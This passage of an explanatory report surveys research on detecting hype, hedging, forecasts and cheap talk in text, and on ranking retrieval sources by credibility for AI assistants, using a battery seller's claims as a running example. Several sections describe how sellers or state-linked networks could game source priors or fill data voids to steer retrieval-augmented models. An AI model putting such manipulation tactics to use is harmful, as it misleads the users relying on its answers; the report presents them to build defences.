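BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored highest after fine-tuning, but it beat the person by only four sentences in a test of about 108. The overall scores also make the task look easier than it is. Four of the 11 adjectives were hype every time they appeared, so a simple word list would catch them. For the other seven, the annotators marked only 57% of the sentences as hype.

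A word list can wrongly flag neutral uses of adjectives, such as "essential" in "essential fatty acid". *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) reduces the problem by having a language model mark the promotional passages first and counting listed words only inside them. Changing fashions in wording are harder to handle. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. As everyone adopts such words, they become less useful for judging any one author. Batalo and colleagues suspect that Llama missed much of the hype because promotional adjectives are now so common in scientific writing.

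A classifier of this kind would flag "revolutionary" on the maker's page but, by design, none of the three figures. Batalo and colleagues focus on value judgments and treat changing "might cause cancer" to "causes cancer" as a separate problem of exaggeration.

### How certain the text makes an event sound

Labels for that problem come from research on event factuality, meaning whether a text presents an event as certain, possible or denied. Saurí and Pustejovsky published FactBank, the most widely used collection of such labels, in 2009. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 112,276 events, each labeled certain, certainly not, possible, possibly not, or undetermined. In its example, "After the play, Alice might celebrate", the play is certain and the celebration is only possible.

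Two groups of annotators gave the same label 96.1% of the time, but agreement was easy because about 94% of the events were certain. Models did much worse on the rest. The researchers averaged each model's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, over the five labels. The best fine-tuned model scored 47.6 out of 100, and GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, scored 42.8.

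Those averages count two very rare labels as heavily as the common ones. The "possible" label matters more for an assistant, and GPT-4 scored 49.8 on it, compared with 94.5 on "certain". It scored only 19.5 at identifying the words that justified its labels. Current models may do much better, but a developer should test them separately on uncertain cases, because cases labeled "certain" will dominate any overall accuracy figure.

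Even a perfect factuality classifier would label the 40% saving as certain, because the annotators had to judge from the text alone. Their labels record what the author commits to, not what is true. An assistant can use the label to report accurately what the maker claims, but if it takes the label to mean that the saving itself is certain, it makes the mistake that developers want to train away.

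The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words. *SciZoom* (2026) counted ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in abstracts on machine learning and language technology from before and after AI writing tools became common. The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive words such as "prove" and "show" barely changed. This fits the idea that AI writing tools remove hedges, although the counts cannot rule out other causes. A copywriter who pastes the engineers' report into such a tool could lose "up to" without meaning to. Word counts can also include words that aren't hedges, such as the "may" in "The battery may stay outdoors", which gives permission.

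Showing that a hedge has disappeared requires comparing two documents. Batalo and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared journal articles with the press releases or news stories about them, looking for claims that had become stronger. An assistant can do the same if the maker's page links to the original forecast. If there is no link, the assistant can search for the $90 billion figure and look for the oldest version. If it can't find the original, it should leave open whether the forecast was hedged, because a missing original doesn't show that the forecaster was sure.

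### Forecasts in company reports

Factuality research has no separate label for forecasts. Accounting researchers needed one because companies' annual and quarterly reports mix past results with expectations. They call these expectations forward-looking statements, which *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) defines as beliefs and opinions about a firm's future events or results. According to *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021), F. Li analysed such statements in 2010 with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. A later classifier, FinBERT-FLS, was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled sentences, according to its Hugging Face description.

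Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, compared FinBERT-FLS with two new "decision models", Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. The two newer models received definitions of the labels but no examples, along with instructions to judge a sentence by its meaning and not just by whether it contains words such as "will" or "expect". This matters because the legal notices in company reports often discuss forward-looking statements without making any.

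| Result on 1,000 sentences | FinBERT-FLS | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Share found: not forward-looking | 97% | 86% | 88% |
| Share found: generic forward-looking | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| Share found: specific forward-looking | 81% | 86% | 89% |

FinBERT-FLS performs best overall, but its advantage comes from boilerplate, such as warnings that results could suffer in a recession, and from sentences that are not about the future. It was also trained on sentences with the same kind of labels, so its training data included examples of how annotators apply them. The newer models found more of the specific statements, in which a company gives its own plan or target, such as "We will open a second factory in 2027."

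The $90 billion forecast is harder to classify. It has a number and a date, but it concerns a whole market, and any battery maker could print it. Under these definitions, it would probably count as generic, the category where the newer models missed the most. A developer who wants to catch market forecasts would therefore do better to write a definition for them than to borrow the accountants' categories. Labelling every sentence an assistant reads is affordable, since Liu and colleagues paid about two to five cents per 1,000 English sentences.

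In *Numerical Claim Detection in Finance*, Shah, Hiray and colleagues (2024) used a division that suits sales pages better. They separated forecasts from established figures in sentences that contain a financial term and an amount of money or a percentage. "Operating income is expected between $2.1 billion and $3.6 billion" is a forecast, while a sentence about last quarter's record revenue is not. Two annotators agreed on 99% of the sentences from analysts' reports and 96% of those from earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. People evidently find it much easier to tell forecasts from established figures than to tell hype from other wording.

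The best fine-tuned models scored about 0.96 on F1, where 1 is perfect. Hand-written keyword rules reached 0.93 on analysts' reports. When GPT-3.5 was given no examples, a more detailed prompt raised its score from 0.70 to 0.92 on analysts' reports and from 0.60 to 0.76 on earnings calls. Developers should therefore not assume that a model will apply their definition of a forecast without detailed instructions.

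However, the keyword rules would fail on the battery maker's page. They match words and phrases such as "expect", "forecast" and "on track to", but not "will", so they would miss "the market will reach $90 billion by 2030". Another rule labels any sentence containing "was" or "were" as an established figure and overrides the rest. Market research firms often write sentences like "The market was worth $12 billion in 2025 and is expected to reach $90 billion by 2030", which the rules would label entirely as fact. A more capable model can avoid the keyword mistake, but it would still need to label the two halves of such a sentence separately.

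### Specific promises and cheap talk

Climate reporting has produced a measure for promises that are hard to check. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, used ClimateBERT, a language model trained further on climate texts, to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies. The model also labelled each commitment as specific or not. Their Cheap Talk Index is

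cheap talk = non-specific commitments / all commitments

A report with 20 commitments, 15 of which give no concrete target, would score 0.75. In a post for investors, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues say that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while the ratio of non-specific to specific commitments grew by almost 80%.

Evidence is mixed on whether the index predicts what companies go on to do. From 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index increased their total emissions more than others did, but the slides show no detectable link over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) examined how much companies talk about climate in earnings calls. More climate talk in the prepared remarks was associated with more news about greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) the following year, but not with changes in emissions. Climate talk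 in the answers to questions had no detectable link to greenwashing news, perhaps because executives have less control over the topics.

General language models can recognise commitments and specificity with moderate success. Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues (2025) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Climate-Eval*, and the best scores were about 0.71 for commitment and 0.79 for specificity, where 1 is perfect. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* that existing detectors rely on surface patterns that carry over poorly to new material. They trained models to rank concrete actions above ambiguous claims, which made the models more robust on unfamiliar categories.

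The battery maker would score well on the climate index, because "40%" and "$90 billion by 2030" are both specific. But a precise number can be cheap talk, in Crawford and Sobel's sense, as easily as a vague promise can. The index treats precision as a sign that a claim can be checked, which is more reasonable in an annual report, where a false figure can have legal consequences, than on a shop's website. A seller who knew that assistants looked for specific claims could add decimal places to its figures.

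### Comparing the wording with the evidence

A better test of a confident sentence is whether the evidence given with it justifies the confidence. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies this test to machine-learning papers. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, searches the rest of the paper for supporting text, tables and figures, and scores the claim for overstatement from 0 to 1.

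In one demonstration, researchers rewrote a published claim several ways and left the evidence unchanged. The version beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version saying the observations "suggest" one of several effects scored 0.1. The rewrites changed the claim's substance as well as its tone, so the example does not isolate the effect of hedging, but it does show the system responding to the gap between claim and evidence.

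Fine-tuning raised a small model's agreement with the reference scores from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5-mini. The reference scores came from eight language models, and some of their ratings drew on the papers' peer reviews. Two human experts checked only 30 examples, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is again perfect. The small model may therefore have learned the other models' habits along with good judgment.

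The method suits scientific papers because the evidence is in the same document as the claim. The maker's page gives no evidence for the 40% saving, and the assistant should say so. If the page linked to a test report, the assistant could check the laboratory result more closely.

Without that comparison, tone is a poor guide in both directions. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured boldness separately from substance in 8,485 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. A judge model then compared the original with each new version and picked the bolder one. To turn these verdicts into scores, the researchers assumed that

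P(a beats b) = π_a / (π_a + π_b)

where π_a and π_b are the strengths of the two styles. A style with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The judge's choices matched the majority of human annotators 88.4% of the time.

The boldness of the original abstracts had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings of the papers (−0.015). Bolder abstracts did receive more citations, about 24 more for each extra point of boldness among papers with similar ratings. If the ratings are a fair guide to quality, a model that discounted every bold abstract would be no more accurate than one that accepted them all. Two-thirds of the AI-written styles were also bolder than the human originals, so bold wording may reflect the writing tool more than the author's motives.

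Honest enthusiasm is common, so a detector of promotional wording has to allow for it. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin was revolutionary, though their own rules would label the word as hype. If an independent tester calls a battery "remarkable" after tracking it in 500 homes for a year, the adjective adds little, but the assistant should still give the trial its full weight.

Sober wording causes the opposite problem. Suppose the maker follows AutoGEO's advice on neutral tone and rewrites its paragraph as "In homes we studied, the battery reduced bills by 40%. Industry research indicates that the home-battery market will reach $90 billion by 2030." A hype detector would flag neither sentence. A good forecast classifier would still flag the second, but its label wouldn't show whether $90 billion is a sensible estimate. The first sentence now looks like a measurement, and the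 assistant would have to look for the study to find out if the maker studied only three sunny houses, or none, because no label based on the wording can reveal that.

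## Rating and ranking sources before the model reads them

When the wording of a claim reveals nothing about the evidence behind it, a system can still consider who published the claim. It already has to choose among sources, because a search may return dozens of pages and the model usually reads only a few.

A source prior is a reliability score that the system gives a source before examining its claims. The system can use the score to rank pages, filter out the lowest-scoring ones, or label each page for the model.

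### Fixed scores for each kind of source

Search tools for RAG often rank pages only by their similarity to the question. They turn the question and each page into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar content, and pick the pages closest to the question. A battery maker's page can easily rank above an independent test because copywriters wrote it to match what homeowners ask.

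Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the similarity by a fixed prior:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × prior(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document and s is the type of source. The priors are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers chose these values for health questions, using their own judgment. The list has no entry for sellers, so a system might treat the maker's page as an organisation's report.

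| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery maker's page | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.630 |
| Government test report | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the maker's page first, and applying the prior reverses the order. The margin is small, so if the maker rewrote its page to raise the similarity to 0.97, the page would score 0.679 and regain first place.

Other systems add the two quantities. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use

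score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

where α sets how much trust counts. With α = 0.6 and the same numbers, the test report wins by 0.84 to 0.78. Addition and multiplication differ most on irrelevant pages. A government page about fishing licences, with a similarity of 0.10, would score 0.09 under multiplication but 0.58 under addition. That would narrowly beat the maker's page if the system classed the maker as an unknown source (0.57). Li and Chen got the most correct answers at α = 0.6 and slightly fewer when α was very high, because trusted but less relevant pages then crowded into the results.

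Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their method on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. For each question, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and rose on two of the ten questions, even though these documents were correctly labeled as AI-generated text or user posts. One likely reason for the weak result is that the prior also removed harmless documents with low ratings, which left room for misleading ones that closely matched the question. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, but the small drop in misleading documents matters more to a developer worried about sales pages than the gain in relevance.

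Developers who don't want to invent priors can use ratings from services such as Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between the two services' ratings, so the scores are not arbitrary. But because these services assess news sites, few battery shops will have a rating.

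A single score per source is also too coarse. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how often to take ibuprofen. A city health commission and a professional physician could both answer reliably, but a system that grades sites by category may rank the physician lower. A fixed prior also lowers the rank of the battery maker's page as much for a question about the battery's price as for one about savings. The score should therefore depend on the question as well as the source.

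### Scores learned from feedback

Li and Chen learn their trust scores instead of fixing them. Their system links documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. It then chooses a trust score t between 0 and 1 for every document so as to minimise

Σ w × (tᵢ − tⱼ)² + Σ w × (tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² + Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)²

The first sum covers linked pairs that should have similar scores, the second covers pairs that contradict each other, and the third covers documents that users have rated. The weight w is the system's confidence in the link, and y is close to 1 for a document that users marked as reliable and close to 0 for one they marked as unreliable. If users mark the maker's page as unreliable, a reseller's page that repeats the 40% figure also loses trust, although nobody has rated it. The maker's accurate price list loses trust too, because it shares a source with the savings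 claim.

With simulated feedback on 30% of documents, the share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the dataset and search tool. The test favored the method, because in two of the three datasets the researchers made up the source groups and never put factual and false documents in the same group. When they removed the links based on shared sources, the share in one comparison fell from 92% to 79%, still well above the 51% for ordinary search.

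The same study suggests that labels help when they include learned trust scores. In one test, a Gemini model answered 28% of questions correctly from ordinary search results. Adding learned trust scores to the same pages raised this to 35%, reranking the pages by trust raised it to 41%, and doing both raised it to 46%. Labels without the learned scores did not help (27%). Keeping poor pages out helped more than labelling them, though developers can also train a model to use credibility labels better.

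*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a simpler scheme that raises or lowers each source's score based on users' feedback on the answers. This suits questions whose answers users can check right away, but a homeowner who clicks "thumbs up" on the 40% figure will not know for a year whether it was right.

### Credibility from agreement

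A system with neither ratings nor feedback can look at which pages agree. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, assume that an ideal true document exists, although nobody can observe it, and that most of the retrieved pages lie close to it. They define the credibility of page i as

sᵢ = 1 / E[‖zᵢ − z\*‖²]

where zᵢ is the page's embedding, z\* is the true document's embedding, and E denotes an expected value. The system cannot measure a page's distance from the true document, but it can measure the distances between pages. If the pages' errors are unrelated, the expected squared distance between two pages equals the sum of their expected squared distances from the truth. Three pages give three such equations, whose solution is

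E[‖zᵢ − z\*‖²] = ½ × (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

where δᵢⱼ is the expected squared distance between pages i and j.

Suppose two independent testers' reports are 0.2 apart by this measure, and each is 1.0 from the maker's page. Each tester's calculated distance from the truth is ½ × (0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.1, which gives a credibility of 10. The maker's calculated distance is ½ × (1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9, which gives a credibility of about 1.1.

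If a reseller that paraphrases the maker's page replaces one tester, the maker and the reseller are 0.2 apart, and both are 1.0 from the remaining tester. The same arithmetic then gives the maker and the reseller a credibility of 10 each and the tester 1.1. This case violates the derivation's requirement that errors be unrelated, because the reseller has copied the maker's errors.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved pages are unreliable. They consider this rare, citing a study of search results from 2016, but sellers have since begun writing pages for AI systems. A search for a particular product may well return mostly pages from the maker, its resellers and sites that earn a commission.

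The system can label each page's credibility in the prompt or scale the model's attention, which governs how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The method often helped on general-knowledge questions. With labels, a small Mistral model's accuracy rose from 43% to 50% on one set of questions and from about 60% to 64% on another. A Gemma model's accuracy fell from 27% to 23% on the first set but rose sharply on others. Embeddings capture topic and phrasing as well as facts, so pages claiming savings of 40% and 4% could appear to agree closely.

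Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, avoid that confusion by comparing individual sentences. A language-inference model judges whether sentences from different pages support or contradict each other, and each claim receives the score

s(c) = log(1 + n) + α × trust + β × r

Here n is the number of supporting claims, trust is a rough rating of the website, and r is the normalised search score. The weights α and β keep the trust and search terms secondary. The logarithm reduces the effect of repetition, so the first supporting claim adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. The system then drops claims that conflict with better-supported ones. If too many contradictions remain, or the surviving claims come from too few websites, it discards the search results and has the model answer from memory.

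With half of the retrieved passages corrupted, this method raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 54% to 83%. With all of them corrupted, the score rose from 40% to 78%, mostly because the model ignored the passages. Without search, it scored 76%.

Both results depend partly on the kind of false information in the test. A language model had rewritten the passages to introduce errors, so the false versions often contradicted one another. A sales campaign repeats one number, so ten resellers would supply ten supporting claims for the 40% saving, from ten different websites and with no contradictions. Even if the system did reject those pages, the model would have learned nothing in training about a battery released last month.

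### Curated collections

An organisation can avoid scoring the open web by letting the model search only pages its staff have vetted. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert articles written between 2011 and 2013 and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

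The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews, compared with 48.5% for answers from the curated collection. But in 35% of the web answers, a reviewer flagged at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy. The figure for curated answers was 6%, but the rates are not comparable because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date.

The 48.5% figure overstates the harm done by the collection's gaps, because the model usually reported when the articles did not cover a question. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those based on the curated articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those based on web sources. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions.

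The poor sources were also hard to detect from the prose, since web answers with a flagged source were not significantly less readable or less relevant.

As a compromise, the researchers also listed trusted websites in the model's instructions but left it free to search elsewhere. This raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to only 21%. Developers who want a model to use particular sources therefore can't rely on instructions and need to enforce the choice in the search tool.

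A consumer organisation could build a similar collection from its own battery tests. A model relying on that collection would answer well about the tested batteries but could not help with others. Someone would have to keep the collection current, and whoever chose the articles would decide what readers could learn. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of giving a public body that power and prefer to measure and disclose the quality of sources.

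### Poor pages on reputable sites

Ratings of whole websites miss differences between their pages. The sites the Icelandic reviewers flagged included Vísir, a mainstream news portal that 61% of the public considers politically independent. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public, which the portal keeps separate from its own reporting. A prior for the whole site would give those pieces the same score as that reporting.

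Sellers can exploit these priors. Suppose the battery maker pays a newspaper to run an article that matches the homeowner's question with a similarity of 0.95. With the prior of 0.75 for established news, the article scores 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.713, higher than the government test report (0.675) and the maker's own page (0.630). The prior therefore makes space in the newspaper more valuable to the maker. The experiment with the invented concept suggests that posting on a respected forum works similarly.

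Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with falsely elevated source labels were harder to suppress. A better system would score the author, the section and the sponsor. If it recognised the newspaper article as the maker's advertising and applied the maker's prior of 0.70, the article's score would fall to 0.665 and the test report would return to first place. The system can recognise the advertising only if the newspaper discloses the payment or the payment is evident from the text.

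### Data voids

Some topics have few or no reliable sources to rank, so poor ones dominate the search results. These topics are called data voids.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, examined data voids using claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and suggested that the network was publishing in bulk to influence AI systems. In April 2025, the researchers ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers.

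Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. If bulk publishing had influenced the chatbots generally, citations should also have appeared on well-known topics. Most answers that cited the network warned readers or debunked the claim, but about a third of those that did not endorse it presented its stories among "conflicting reports".

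The pattern fits data voids better than mass manipulation, although the researchers used few prompts and almost all the citations came from Copilot. Both explanations can also be true, since a publisher can look for a void and fill it.

When a new product launches, its maker has written most of the pages about it. Reranking cannot fix this, because some page will rank first even if all of them are poor. The FORGE benchmark tests credibility re-ranking on fake products. A system also needs a minimum score, and pages below it should count only as records of what their publishers claim. If the minimum is too high, the system will leave too many questions unanswered, as a curated collection does.

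### What assistants cite

Commercial assistants already choose among sources, though their developers rarely explain how. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) audited four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, covering health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They asked about each claim both as someone checking it and as someone who believed it. They rated the cited sites, mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, and measured groundedness, the share of an answer's factual statements that its cited sources support.

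| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Statements supported by any cited source | Statements supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

GPT-5 supported more of its statements than GPT-4o did, but fewer of them with credible sources. Measuring only groundedness would reward the careless assistant that repeated the 40% figure with a link to the maker's page. Non-credible sources can also support much of an answer even if they are rarely cited. When Qwen Chat cited one, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sources.

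When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. The product switched to this mode automatically in 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have had better sources available. The credibility rates also leave out sites without a rating, which would exclude most shops.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines linked to about four pages per answer, while the traditional ones returned about ten, so each poor source matters more in an AI answer. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI search. The AI engines mostly cited less popular sites than Google and Bing did, and their sources were no more credible overall.

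*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 systems 100 queries, 20 each on shopping, multi-step reasoning, fact-checking, debates and everyday social questions. It rated 3,996 cited pages individually, from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, author accountability, transparent ownership, the website's authority and clear layout. The overall score gives each content measure 1.5 times the weight of each of the others and is scaled to 100.

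GPT-5 came first with 89.1, Grok 4.1 Fast second with 83.4 and a search tool from Gensee third with 81.8. Google's ordinary search came seventh with 79.9. GPT-5 scored below Google on relevance, so its lead came mainly from accountable, authoritative and neutral sources. But GPT-5 had the lowest credibility rate in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, so a system's rank depends heavily on the questions and the ratings. Newer models have since replaced most of these systems.

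Jin and colleagues draw four main conclusions: AI search should weight credibility explicitly, better sources tend to accompany better answers, the best systems find good pages outside Google's top results, and good search can substitute for a model's reasoning. The last rests on a narrow margin, since a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee's search tool and a reasoning version scored 75.8 with a weaker one. One of the researchers works at Gensee, so the paper has a conflict of interest on the value of good search tools.

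A language model did the scoring after being calibrated on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded. Its average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. Shopping queries scored highest of the five types on factual accuracy and freshness, perhaps because product pages contain many current specifications.

That suggests a problem with rating whole pages, because a neutral tone can make up for missing evidence. Suppose the battery maker's page scores 5 each for relevance, freshness, ownership and layout, 4 for the website's authority, 3 each for author accountability and factual accuracy, and 2 for neutrality. Its accuracy score is 3 because the 40% savings claim has no evidence. The weighted total is 77.9, just below the 78.3 that the lowest-ranked system averaged across all its sources. Rewriting the page in a neutral tone, without adding evidence, could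 raise neutrality to 4 and the total to 84.2, higher than the average for every system except GPT-5.

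## How models weigh motive and source quality when they read

Ranking and filtering determine which pages reach the model. If the battery maker's page is among them, the model still has to adjust its trust in the page based on the seller's intentions and incentives. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance.

Wu and colleagues tested language models in three experiments, using the rational model of vigilance as a benchmark. The models did well when the motive was obvious but badly on real adverts.

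### Advice and overheard answers

The first experiment tested whether models treat deliberate advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. In the game it used, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets harder ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either the first player's advice, which may be a lie, or the first player's actual answer, and can then change the guess. In the cooperative version, both players earn money if either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earns money, so the first player has a reason to mislead.

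An advert resembles the advice, while an internal test log that leaked from the battery maker would resemble the overheard answer.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people in an earlier version of the game, they moved their guesses less after advice than after an overheard answer, and less when the players were competing. They were also easier to sway than people, who moved about a third of the way towards the other player's number. When the models reasoned step by step before revising, they moved more than 60% of the way in three out of four cases. Some of this may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right less than half the time and the other player had seen an easier picture.

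### Speakers with known motives

The second experiment reused the credit-card, house and prescription problems that Oktar and colleagues had given to people. Each problem paired four speakers with four possible payments, for 16 combinations. A doctor, for example, might have received between $0 and $10,000 from the drug's manufacturer.

The models rated each recommended product from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the product ratings. The correlation shows whether a model's product ratings reflect its ratings of the speakers' motives, but not whether the motive ratings are correct.

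The four larger models that answered without extended reasoning did well, with correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the lowest of the four. Their ratings were even closer to people's, with correlations above 0.92. The correlations for three small open models were only 0.29 to 0.61.

However, the motive was hard to miss, because the prompt stated the payment and all 16 speakers appeared in one conversation in which nothing else changed. By contrast, the battery maker's page does not open by stating how much the company earns from each sale.

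### Real adverts

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the brand names so the models could not rely on what they already knew about the products. Each model saw the video's title, the channel's name and description, and the words of the advert, then rated the product. It separately rated how much the channel cared about its viewers and how valuable the sponsorship was to the channel.

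The researchers then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt. It asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table shows each model's correlation with the rational model, averaged over four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Stated motives | Real adverts | Real adverts, extra sentence |
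|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The rational model's predictions account for about 80% of the variation in the ratings when the correlation is 0.9, and about 1% when it is 0.1. No language model's correlation exceeded 0.19 on the real adverts under any version of the original prompt.

The extra sentence raised the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. The average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The largest gain, from −0.006 to 0.312, came when GPT-4o advised a user and answered without writing out its reasoning. Even in that case, the predictions accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

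The prompt's exact wording mattered. Wu and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o what the speaker was trying to achieve, which gave an average correlation of 0.06, and whether the recommendation might be biased, which gave 0.12. The sentence about intentions and incentives gave 0.21.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the other material in an advert distracts models from the speaker's motives. The gain from the extra sentence fits this explanation, and so does a comparison by length. With the extra sentence, correlations were higher for the shortest quarter of adverts than for the longest in 10 of 12 comparisons, and close to zero for both in the other two. But each quarter contained only about 75 adverts, and long adverts may differ from short ones in other ways. Cutting the same adverts to different lengths would be a better test.

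Part of the fall may also be reasonable. In the credit-card problem, the card stayed the same, so the main thing to judge was the speaker's motive. Real adverts describe different products, and some give better reasons to buy than others. A sensible reader's ratings would reflect those reasons, which the rational model ignores. Wu and colleagues say the models may have been responding to signs of competence.

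The experiment also had no independent measure of product quality. The extra sentence made the models' ratings more consistent with their own views of the sponsors, but nobody knows whether it made the ratings more accurate. A developer can still try it with very little effort.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied source quality instead of motive. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already know the answers, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of seven sources. Roughly from most to least trustworthy, these were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling documents with no named author.

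Every document came with a web address, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant pages. The instructions told the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
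- **Filtering a summary.** The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable one.

The table shows how often six of the models failed, averaged over the sources.

| Model | Dubious source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 93.4% | 19.7% | 67.5% |
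| o3-mini | 98.7% | 4.2% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| o3 | 99.7% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 9.3% | 23.2% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested two Gemma 3 models and two Llama 3 models. The larger versions were not reliably better. On contradictions, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama failed 32% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version failed 30%. Newer models have replaced all four.

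The first column looks worst partly because the model could reply only with an answer or "I don't know", so it had no way to add "according to a fan-fiction story". An assistant without that restriction can tell the homeowner that the 40% figure comes from the maker. The instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources is also ambiguous when only one source covers the question. Still, the result resembles the case of the invented Apollo-9 wristband, in which chatbots repeated absurd claims that no other page contradicted.

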